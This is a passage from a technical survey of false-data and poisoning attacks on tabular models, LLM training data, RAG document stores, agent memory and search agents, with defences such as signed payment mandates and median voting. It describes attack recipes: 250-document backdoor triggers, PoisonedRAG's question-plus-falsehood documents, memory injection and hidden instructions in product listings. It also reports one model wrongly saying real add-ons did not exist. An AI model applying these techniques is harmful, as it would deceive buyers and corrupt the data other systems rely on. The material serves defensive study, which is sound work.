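Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, dropped the requirement that a change be hard to notice. They argued that it is unclear whether anyone would notice a payment going from $200 to $201, or an Android phone becoming an iPhone. It also may not matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past a detector has succeeded, however different it looks from the original $200. *TabAttackBench* (2025) still scores attacks on both their success and how hard they are to notice.

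If cost is the limit, the attacker's problem is to

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t and x′ ∈ F

where x is the true row, x′ is the altered one, c is the cost of getting from one to the other, f is the model's decision and t is the decision the attacker wants. F is the set of feasible rows, which leaves out impossible values and any change the attacker has no way to make. Kireev and colleagues mostly used a version in which the attacker has a fixed budget and looks for any feasible row within it that flips the decision. Costs can differ between fields, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it.

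They also allowed for the attacker's gain. An attack's utility is its gain minus its cost, and a rational attacker goes ahead only if the utility is high enough. Suppose a fake review costs $2 and the seller of C earns $20 on each extra sale. Lifting C to the 4.5 threshold takes roughly 200 five-star reviews, which cost around $400, so the seller profits only if they bring in more than 20 extra sales. The eight one-star reviews that would disqualify B cost $16 but win C no sales. A seller who can type a rating straight into the product feed spends almost nothing, so one extra sale is enough to make a profit, leaving aside the risk of getting caught.

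Kireev and colleagues found such changes with a simple search that tries changing one field at a time, keeps the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar, and repeats. The attacker needs to see the scores for the rows it submits but doesn't need to know how the model works. On card payments, where the fraudster could change the card type, email domain and device, keeping only the best candidate at each step succeeded as often as keeping 10 or 100.

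They also found that training a model to resist every attack equally can leave it weaker against attackers who care more about some targets than others. A defender needs only a lower bound on an attacker's costs, because a model that holds up when attacks are cheap also holds up when they are expensive. Where sellers supply their own ratings, though, that lower bound is close to zero, so planning around the attacker's budget gives little protection.

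### Rules that tie fields together

Kireev and colleagues avoided fields that depend on one another, but real records contain many of them. For example, a loan's monthly payment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an applicant who changes only the amount creates an inconsistent record. A bank may also calculate extra fields that the applicant never sees. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built these complications into a benchmark with five datasets, covering credit, phishing, botnets, malware and survival in intensive care. They assumed that a monitoring system would reject any row that broke a known rule.

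Their attack has two stages. The first uses the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each field would affect the output. The second tries many variations and combines the most successful ones to make new ones. Both stages favour rows that obey the rules. The table shows accuracy on the credit dataset for five neural networks with ordinary training.

| Model | Accuracy on true rows | Accuracy under attack |
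|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% |

A bank choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked TabTransformer and ranked STG last. The investment agents had a similar problem, since their quality scores hardly changed when their risk data was false. Training on attacked examples raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack to 70.3%, but it left STG classifying only 15.6% of unaltered rows correctly.

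Simonetto and colleagues found that tests which ignore the rules between fields make models look safer than they are, probably because attempts are wasted on rows that the system would reject. For models with ordinary training, scores against attacks that ignored the rules had no relation to scores against attacks that obeyed them.

Rules can also make a real attack harder. All the models withstood the attack on the malware dataset, which has 24,222 fields and seven rules, each involving most of the fields. An attacker who changes one value must change many others to match. C's record has far fewer such links, and in the sample feed nothing ties the average rating to the price or title.

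### Models that read their evidence at the last moment

A tabular foundation model is closer to an agent than a credit model is. Its developers train it on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. In use, it receives a set of labelled rows, called the context, and predicts the label of a new row without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known examples. An attacker can alter either the new row or the context.

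In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) altered the new row using the two-stage attack from TabularBench. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, with two conventional models for comparison.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
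| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, and much worse than STG. These are worst cases, because the attacker had full access to the model and its context. When the attacker prepared the false rows on a copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the context, accuracy on the credit data fell to 46%. But false rows prepared on VIME, a completely different model, cut it to 9.9%, so keeping the context secret isn't a reliable defence. Putting altered rows with correct labels into the context helped more, raising TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% with almost no loss on true rows.

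Some of the damage in tests like these would happen with any change to the data, because the models are generally fragile. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimised attack with random changes of the same maximum size, using records of network traffic. With the largest changes on one dataset, random noise fooled TabICL only 0.6 percentage points less often than the attack did. For TabPFN-2.5, the gap reached 38 points on the same dataset with smaller changes. The researchers let the attack alter every field without checking whether real traffic could produce the resulting row, so the results show a weakness in the models but don't show that a hacker could exploit it.

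The context was even easier to attack. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced a single context row with a mislabeled copy of the row the model was about to classify. The experiment covered 30 datasets, with contexts of up to 2,400 rows. For comparison, Alparslan trained three conventional models on the same rows.

| Model | Correct predictions reversed by one false row |
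|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN | 65% |
| TabICL | 53% |
| CatBoost | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Three rows with false labels reversed almost every targeted prediction by TabPFN and TabICL but hardly changed their performance on other rows. The same rows with correct labels reversed almost none, so the false labels caused the reversals.

TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote among the context rows, so we can see how this happens. In the cases where the prediction flipped, rows supporting the wrong answer held 11% of the vote on average before the attack. Afterwards, the false row held 31% and the genuine rows supporting the wrong answer held 45%. The false row therefore changed the prediction mainly by increasing the weight of those genuine rows. Alparslan describes this as sound inference from forged evidence, a description that also fits the agent that buys C.

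The position of false rows matters more than their number. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), flipping the labels of the most central context rows lowered TabPFN's average score across 49 datasets only from 0.854 to 0.828. In the few of Alparslan's cases where the context already held a true duplicate of the row being predicted, a single false copy never overrode it. The attacker must also know the row in advance and have permission to write to the context's source, and a search for duplicates would expose the false copy.

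Nassiri and colleagues planted a hidden signal by giving ten rows in a 2,000-row context the same unusual marker and labelling them all harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified malicious traffic with that marker as harmless 96% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time. The marker set some fields ten standard deviations above their average, which a range check should catch. When the researchers could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, accuracy didn't fall systematically, even with a fifth of the context chosen that way. But they tried only one way of choosing rows, and leaving out a well-chosen row can mislead a shopping agent.

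### When people know the rule

People sometimes change their own figures without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit, but once parents knew this, they could fill the attic with books nobody reads. The count would be accurate, so checking it against the house would find no error, but the school would learn nothing about the child from it.

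Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. The other, the Contestant, knows the rule and replaces its true input x with whichever y gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the Contestant changes its input only if that costs less than 2. The Jury's aim is to classify people correctly by their original inputs, after allowing for the changes they will make.

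Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 50 more to get a place. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, families with as few as 50 books can buy enough to qualify. If it publishes 150, only families that started with at least 100 can reach it. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, although a family with 100 books has to buy 50 it doesn't need.

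The same solution works badly for headphones. Suppose every seller would inflate its rating by up to 0.4 stars. With a known threshold of 4.5, all three listings can qualify, and the agent buys A because it is cheapest. With a threshold of 4.9, only B can qualify. But if B's seller is honest, B stays at 4.6 and the agent buys nothing. Raising the threshold only works if all sellers inflate their ratings by about as much as expected, and it penalises sellers who don't.

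Finding the best rule can also be hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for simple costs, such as the price of extra books, but prove that for general costs even a good approximation is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Exact answers aren't always necessary in practice. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and the cost estimate was only roughly right.

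Hardt and colleagues point out that a secret rule can leak and that outsiders can often work it out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that hiding a fixed rule stops helping once the people it classifies combine what they have observed. Choosing between two rules at random can work better, because someone who makes the changes needed to satisfy one may still fail the other. The best random choice is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule.

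Some responses to a known rule are welcome. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) describes research on rules that encourage real improvement, such as studying to pass an exam. Similarly, a seller can respond to the buyer's threshold by making better headphones to raise C's rating.

### Three meters and two unknowns

A power grid's control centre estimates the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each junction, from meter readings. Since meters fail, the software checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proves that an attacker who knows the grid's layout and controls the right meters can get false readings past this check.

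In the simplified linear model they used, the readings z depend on the state x:

z = Hx + e

H is a fixed grid of numbers that describes how the lines connect, and e stands for small meter errors. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings the estimate would produce. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the software reports bad data.

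Suppose a system has two unknown quantities and three meters. The first meter measures one quantity, the second the other, and the third their sum, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true readings are 10, 20 and 30. If all three meters are equally reliable, the best fit minimizes the sum of squared errors.

| Change | Readings | Best estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
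| None | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 0 |
| First meter raised by 5 | 15, 20, 30 | 13.3, 18.3 | 2.9 |
| First and third raised by 5 | 15, 20, 35 | 15, 20 | 0 |

When only the first reading changes, the best estimate implies readings of 13.3, 18.3 and 31.7. Each actual reading differs from its implied value by about 1.7, so the overall residual is √(3 × 1.67²), or about 2.9. The software can detect an error but can't identify which meter is wrong, because raising the second reading by 5 or lowering the third by 5 would leave exactly the same residual.

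When the first and third readings both rise by 5, the residual disappears. The readings now describe a different grid perfectly, one in which the first quantity is 15. In general, suppose the attacker picks any error c to add to the state and changes the readings by a = Hc. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

Here c is (5, 0), so a is (5, 0, 5). The residual is the same as before the attack. A stricter threshold can't help, because it would reject the false readings only if it also rejected the true ones.

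With m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find such a change. In the example that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so any two meters are enough, but an error in only one would always leave a residual. In larger grids, far fewer than m − n + 1 meters can be enough. In a simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, adding a chosen error to one part of the state usually took 10 meters, and the easiest undetected attack took only four. Attackers who controlled a random set of meters needed 30% to 70% of the grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

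Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are hard to carry out, because power companies usually keep the grid's layout secret and protect their meters. The tests were also simulations using a simplified model. The algebra shows that a defender needs enough secure meters to determine the whole state from those meters alone. In the three-meter example, two secure meters are enough because the attacker can't change the third without leaving a residual, but if only one is secure, the attacker can always alter the other two together.

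### What carries over to agents

The findings on consistent false data apply most directly to shop listings. If a shop's feed listed how many reviews gave each star rating, a displayed average of 4.6 would conflict with counts that average 4.1, much as the altered first meter conflicted with the third. But a seller who writes the whole record can change the counts to match. ToxicBench's agents did well when one of three copies of an answer was false, but failed every time when all three were.

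The sample record for C is easier to falsify than the grid. None of its other fields determines the rating, so each value is effectively a separate unknown. With as many meters as unknowns, m − n + 1 is 1, and a single false reading fits perfectly. A developer can add related fields for software to compare, but this protects the buyer only if the attacker can't write enough of them to keep the record consistent.

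The feasibility of a change and the resources it requires also matter for agents, although the resources depend on the attacker. C's seller can raise its rating with a few keystrokes, while a reviewer would need a few hundred posts and an outsider would have to break into the system. The same agent can therefore be safe from one attacker but vulnerable to another. A test should state which fields its attacker can change and what resources each change requires, as Kireev and colleagues do.

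Gradient-based attacks mostly don't work on commercial agents, because a seller can't inspect an agent's inner workings to see how each field affects a purchase. Neither the second stage of the TabularBench attack nor Kireev and colleagues' search needs gradients, but both rely on a numerical score for each attempt. A seller usually sees only whether the agent bought the product, so it would have to try each rating many times and count the sales. This is slower, but much of the work is unnecessary because shopping agents strongly prefer higher ratings.

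A tabular model's input is also fixed, while an agent can decide what to look up next. It may open the reviews or search another shop, which adds information the attacker doesn't control. But an agent receives a table as text, and *The Power of Order* (2026) found that shuffling a table's rows and columns can make language models answer worse, even though every value is still true. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) reports that most earlier work on how language models answer questions about tables assumed well-formed tables.

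Finally, an agent has no published decision rule. Part of the rule is in the user's request, which the seller of C never sees, and the same request can lead to different purchases on different days. This makes any one sale harder to predict, but a seller dealing with thousands of agents can see from its own sales that 4.5 is a common cutoff and set C's rating just above it.

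## False records planted in training data, document stores and memory

The seller of C changes a live feed, and an agent receives the false rating the next time it searches. An attacker can also plant a false record in advance, in the text a developer trains a model on, the document store an agent searches, or the agent's own memory of earlier work. This is data poisoning, and the mislabelled row planted in a tabular model's context was a small example of it.

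| Place | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | A way to publish text that a developer collects and keeps | Until further training wears it away or the developer retrains the model | Potentially everyone who uses the model |
| Document store | A way to add or edit a document | Until someone removes or corrects the document | Anyone whose question brings it up |
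| Agent memory | A way to make the agent save a record | Across sessions, until someone deletes the record | One user, or everyone who shares the memory |

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each one began like an ordinary document, then continued with a fixed trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase and write normally otherwise.

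An attack with 250 planted documents worked on every size of model, though 100 were too few. The number of documents mattered and their percentage of the training data hardly did, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack.

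It is less clear how long such a trigger lasts. In a related test, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The researchers didn't test whether triggers survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training set.

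Planting a trigger is different from teaching a model a false claim. A trigger ties a behaviour to a phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so nothing in the clean text contradicts it, which may be why adding more clean text made so little difference. True statements of a well-known fact, however, contradict any false claim about it. A trigger also has no effect until its phrase appears, while a learned falsehood can affect any answer on its subject. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 250 how many false web pages it would take to teach a model that C has a rating of 4.6.

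### How a falsehood gets into training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in training data. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages instead of posting them. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

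0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, as long as the crawler visited them all and the sites accepted the posts.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the believable false claims. The researchers also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to prefer the favoured company. After the later training that made them into assistants, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Even the lowest dose in these tests was about six times the share of training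 tokens that the 250 documents made up for the largest model.

### From a learned falsehood to a decision

A model can learn a false fact and still not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

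The researchers then used the models' answers to decide a game. A board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers. Training on false statements raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on true statements. The rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven, which explains part of why the increase was small, but probably not all of it. On individual questions where only one of the two capitals was in the group, the smallest model's answer favored the false capital 42% of the time after false training, compared with about 28% after true training.

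A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still choose the false capital on a board. In a test with half as many false statements, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards. On 26 of those, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false number that had circulated outside the lab. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 included the figure 183.

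With more training, the number of replies giving the exact number fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But wrong outcomes, which the researchers counted by checking each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The model seems to have kept the idea that the number was large. The posts can't account for all of these errors, because neutral training also produced 68 wrong outcomes, and no model reported the true figure of 24 at the end. Still, this suggests that training data is a poor place to plant an exact value. The seller of C needs the agent to read 4.6 instead of 4.4, and a vague impression that C is well liked wouldn't get C past the threshold.

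Later training on the true facts didn't always undo the damage. In one experiment, where false statements about capitals had replaced the true ones, this training restored the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But the corrected models won only 10.8% of games, worse than guessing, while models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same training. When the false statements had been added beside the true ones, the corrected models won 82.7%. An outsider posting on the web can only add false statements in this way, because the true ones remain.

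### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first looking up facts in a store of documents. Many systems work this way. A retriever turns the question and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. It then passes the language model the few documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

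Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted document must do to control the answer to a chosen question.

- Retrieval condition: the document must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it.
- Generation condition: the model must give the attacker's answer when it has that document as context.

Their attacker can add documents but can't read the store or query the model. Editing Wikipedia or publishing fake news might be enough if the store draws on them, and an insider could write to a company's private store. The attacker meets the first condition by copying the question into the document, and the second by having a language model write a short false passage, such as a story about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

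The attack planted five texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million. Each text combined the question with a false passage, and the attack produced the chosen answer 97% of the time. When the texts contained only the question, the retriever always found them, but the attack succeeded 3% of the time. When they contained only the false passage, the retriever found about half of them, and the success rate was 69%.

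The 97% figure comes from an extreme case. The system retrieved five texts per question, so five planted texts could fill the model's entire context and leave no true passage to contradict them. The ToxicBench tool results were similar, since they gave the same false answer in all three places.

### What later work found

According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), several attacks now plant only one document per question, and some present the falsehood as an update. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted text says that many outdated sources give the old answer and that the latest data confirms the new one, so the true passages seem to support the attacker's story. In one case in *Confundo* (2026), the planted falsehood is a phone number. The paper's attack is designed to keep working when users reword their questions.

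Success rates depend on what counts as success. PoisonedRAG's main measure counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a success, even if the reply rejected that answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 questions. The false answer appeared in 60 replies, but another model judged that only 35 endorsed it. With five planted passages per question, 96 replies contained it. Checking only whether a reply contains the false answer is therefore least reliable when the model also has true passages.

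Defences can fail or add errors. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answers from 35% to 61%. A detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five, when the false passages had become the norm. Methods that combine answers from separate documents need enough genuine documents to work.

Most of these payloads are invented prose. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) comes closer to false data by changing only the dollar amounts in tax guidance. Raising one deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 barely changed the embedding, which had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1 to the original. An edited record therefore meets the retrieval condition automatically, because it comes up for the same questions as the true record.

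Patil offers a proof that treats the embedding as an average over a document's n tokens. If a number takes up t tokens, changing it moves the embedding by at most

(t / n) × B

where B is the largest change in any one token's representation. The size of the change in dollars doesn't appear. The proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay the same, which isn't true of the models Patil tested, so the measurements are better evidence. Across 174 altered passages and two embedding models, no change was large enough to cross the usual detection thresholds. In a separate test of 100 attacks, four defences that rely on embeddings missed 79% to 90% of the false amounts, though Patil had rebuilt three of them from their published descriptions. A larger test altered 430 amounts from real tax documents, and the one embedding defence it included missed about 82% of them.

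The evidence on the generation condition is thin. A very small model repeated the false amount in all eight questions Patil tried, but this is weak evidence about current models. The attacker also needs permission to edit official documents. The seller of C can already edit C's record, and a search for headphones will return that record whether its rating is 4.1 or 4.6.

### Search agents and manipulated web claims

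On the open web, an attacker can publish pages but can't edit anyone else's. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often search agents recommend a product because of such pages. They ran 13 models on 44 requests about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with manipulated ones. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product.

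The success rate averaged 13.4% and ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended heavily on the kind of manipulation.

| Manipulation | Average success |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| False facts hidden in a page | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search summary only | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three different sources that agree | 24.8% |
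| An authority and two sources that cite it | 37.2% |

The tests in the first two rows used the same hiding places. For Gemini 3 Flash, hidden facts succeeded 18.2% of the time and hidden instructions 2.3%, which fits the pattern in the trading and log-analysis studies. This model's rate rose from 39% with one source to 77% with three different sources that agreed, but repeating a single source made almost no difference.

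These rates are for attackers whose pages already rank near the top, so they overstate the success of someone who has only published a page. The tests also used prose to promote unfamiliar brands and left genuine results on the list, whereas a false rating in a shop's feed has no rival results to contradict it.

Resistance also had a drawback. In a separate test, the researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a program for running agents. With no manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests, and in eight it said that OpenClaw, or a way to get such an add-on, did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers added false sources, it recommended an invented add-on every time.

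### Records in an agent's memory

Some agents save notes or past exchanges and retrieve them for later tasks. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) breaks an attack on this memory into three stages: the agent must save the false information, retrieve it later and act on it. The last two stages match PoisonedRAG's conditions.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user might get an agent to save, retrieve and act on false records. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent to save a false link between two records, such as a claim that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the link and looks up the second. The attacker got the records into memory 98.2%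 of the time and changed the agent's later reasoning 76.8% of the time.

The attack assumes that all users share one memory, and it was tested on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) adds that the tests mostly used idealised conditions. The medical database stays correct, but the agent attaches its values to the wrong person, so the attack is closer to ToxicBench's swapped names than to a false number.

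*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attacks that feed an agent corrupted tool data, which it saves to memory as part of its normal work. If a shopping agent noted that C has a rating of 4.6, the note could remain after the shop corrected the rating. False account records in the trading study could have a similarly lasting effect by leaving an agent with extra shares. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% for six classes of memory attack on two agents, though this average isn't specific to false values. It also finds that defences against prompt injection only partly cover these attacks.

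### From poisoning to one altered tool result

A planted record changes a decision only if it gets through several steps. A developer's filters might remove it, a retriever might pass over it, an agent might never save it, or the agent might not act on it. An altered tool result is already in the agent's context, so only the last step remains. Evidence about whether models act on poisoned documents also applies to tool results, because both reach the model as text it is supposed to use. It is also reasonable to infer that a large amount of true data elsewhere gives little protection. The 2.7 million clean texts in PoisonedRAG's store didn't help a model that received only five passages, and a thousand accurate ratings elsewhere in a shop's catalogue won't correct C's false one.

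These figures aren't a sound basis for predicting the effect of false ratings. The 250 documents changed the model itself and taught it a response to a phrase, while a false rating doesn't change the model and normally affects one task. PoisonedRAG's 97% comes from contexts in which the attacker had supplied most of the text. Low rates are equally unreliable as a guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the products promoted on manipulated web pages, but it rarely questioned the false risk scores in the financial advice study.

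## Trusted sources, independent comparison and limits on action

Verification prompts, retries and reliability labels depend on the agent's own judgement or on the tool that supplied the false data. An agent that accepts C's rating of 4.6 could still make the right purchase if software outside the model established where the rating came from, compared it with ratings the seller can't edit, or restricted what the agent may order. None of these measures requires the model to detect anything odd about a number. They all have drawbacks, though, and the largest is often that they reject good offers.

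### Signatures on purchases

Provenance is a record of who produced a value and how it reached the agent. A digital signature is the usual way to establish it. The signature is a code that the author of a record computes from its contents and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed, so it would detect that a signed price had been cut from $92 to $50 by an interceptor.

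The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to control agents' purchases. Google introduced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software, not a language model, has to check each purchase.

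A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what the user has authorised. Users can approve each final order themselves, or sign a set of conditions and let the agent buy while they are away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the second mode autonomous. In that mode, the headphones purchase might go like this.

1. The user signs a mandate for one pair of headphones, either A, B or C, from this shop and for no more than $100.
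2. The agent reads the listings and picks C because of its false rating.
3. The shop signs a checkout for C at $92.
4. The agent signs one mandate for the checkout and another for the payment. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed checkout, which ties them to this order.
5. The payment provider checks the amount and the payee, and the shop checks the item. Everything matches, so the payment goes through.

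The false rating caused harm in the second step, which AP2 doesn't cover because product catalogues are outside its scope. The sample checkout in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the item's identifier, title and price and the shop's shipping and returns policies, but no rating. AP2's built-in conditions cover matters such as merchants, items, amounts and dates. None requires a rating of at least 4.5 or the cheapest qualifying item, although developers can define new conditions.

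In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested an attack that comes before the signatures. They built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and hid instructions in a product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and every mandate was still valid. This confirms that a manipulated choice can have valid signatures. It doesn't show how often a false rating would work, because the attack was prompt injection on an old model.

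The signed checkout lets software enforce a spending limit when an order contains only an item number, because the software can read the total that the shop signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) adds that a payment mandate fails verification if someone applies it to a different checkout.

These protections work only if someone enforces them. AP2's documents require the payee to be on the user's list, but *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that version 0.2.0 does not enforce limits on payees. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers AP2 and three other protocols, concludes that checking messages one at a time isn't enough, because the authorisation, the payment and the service also have to match one another.

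The card industry is working on similar records. EMVCo, which manages the EMV card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to let the parties to a payment find out what the consumer authorised. That would help settle whether the user had allowed a purchase of headphones, but not whether C deserved its rating.

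### Who would have to sign the rating

AP2 doesn't specify the contents of a checkout, so a shop could include the rating in what it signs. The signature would then prove that the shop had stated a rating of 4.6, but not that buyers had given C that rating, because a dishonest shop can sign a false number.

AP2's signed records are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, so a buyer could point to the false 4.6 when asking for a refund. This should deter a shop with a reputation to protect more than a scammer who can replace a fake shop within hours.

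The buyer would be better protected if an independent review site signed each rating together with the product's identifier, the number of reviews and the date. C's seller couldn't produce a signed 4.6 without the site's key, and couldn't copy B's rating onto C because the identifier wouldn't match. To get a signed 4.6, the seller would have to buy about 200 fake five-star reviews instead of typing a new number. The date is needed because a signature stays valid even after the rating changes. Without it, if C had earned a 4.6 last year and its rating had since fallen, the seller could pass off the old record as current.

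Creating and checking signatures is fast and takes little computing power. The main expense is getting shops and review sites to build the system, and until most of them have, a strict agent will refuse good offers. If B's rating had no signature, the agent would reject the only pair of headphones that really qualified.

### The median of several sources

An agent can also compare sources. Suppose it looks up the going price of some headphones and finds five shops, three honest ones charging $98, $100 and $103 and two fakes listing them at $60. The mean is $84.20, which no honest shop charges. The median, the middle value when the prices are in order, is $98. If the fakes cut their price to one cent, the mean falls to $60.20 but the median stays at $98.

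The median always stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half of the sources are false. Take 2k + 1 sources, of which at most k are false. The median has k values below it and k above. If it were lower than every honest value, then the median and the k values below it would all have to be false, which makes k + 1 false sources, one more than there are. The same argument rules out a median above every honest value. (An even number of sources works too, with the average of the two middle values as the median.)

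The median is still within the honest range, but the fakes lowered it by 2%, from $100. Shopping agents often pick a listing that is only 1% cheaper than identical ones, so a shift of that size could decide a sale. A third fake at $60 would make half of the sources false and lower the median to $79.

The number of sources helps only if they go wrong separately. If each is false 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two out of three are false is

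3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. With five sources the chance of a false majority is about 0.9%. But if all five copy one feed, it is still 10%, and the agent has paid for five lookups to learn what one would have told it.

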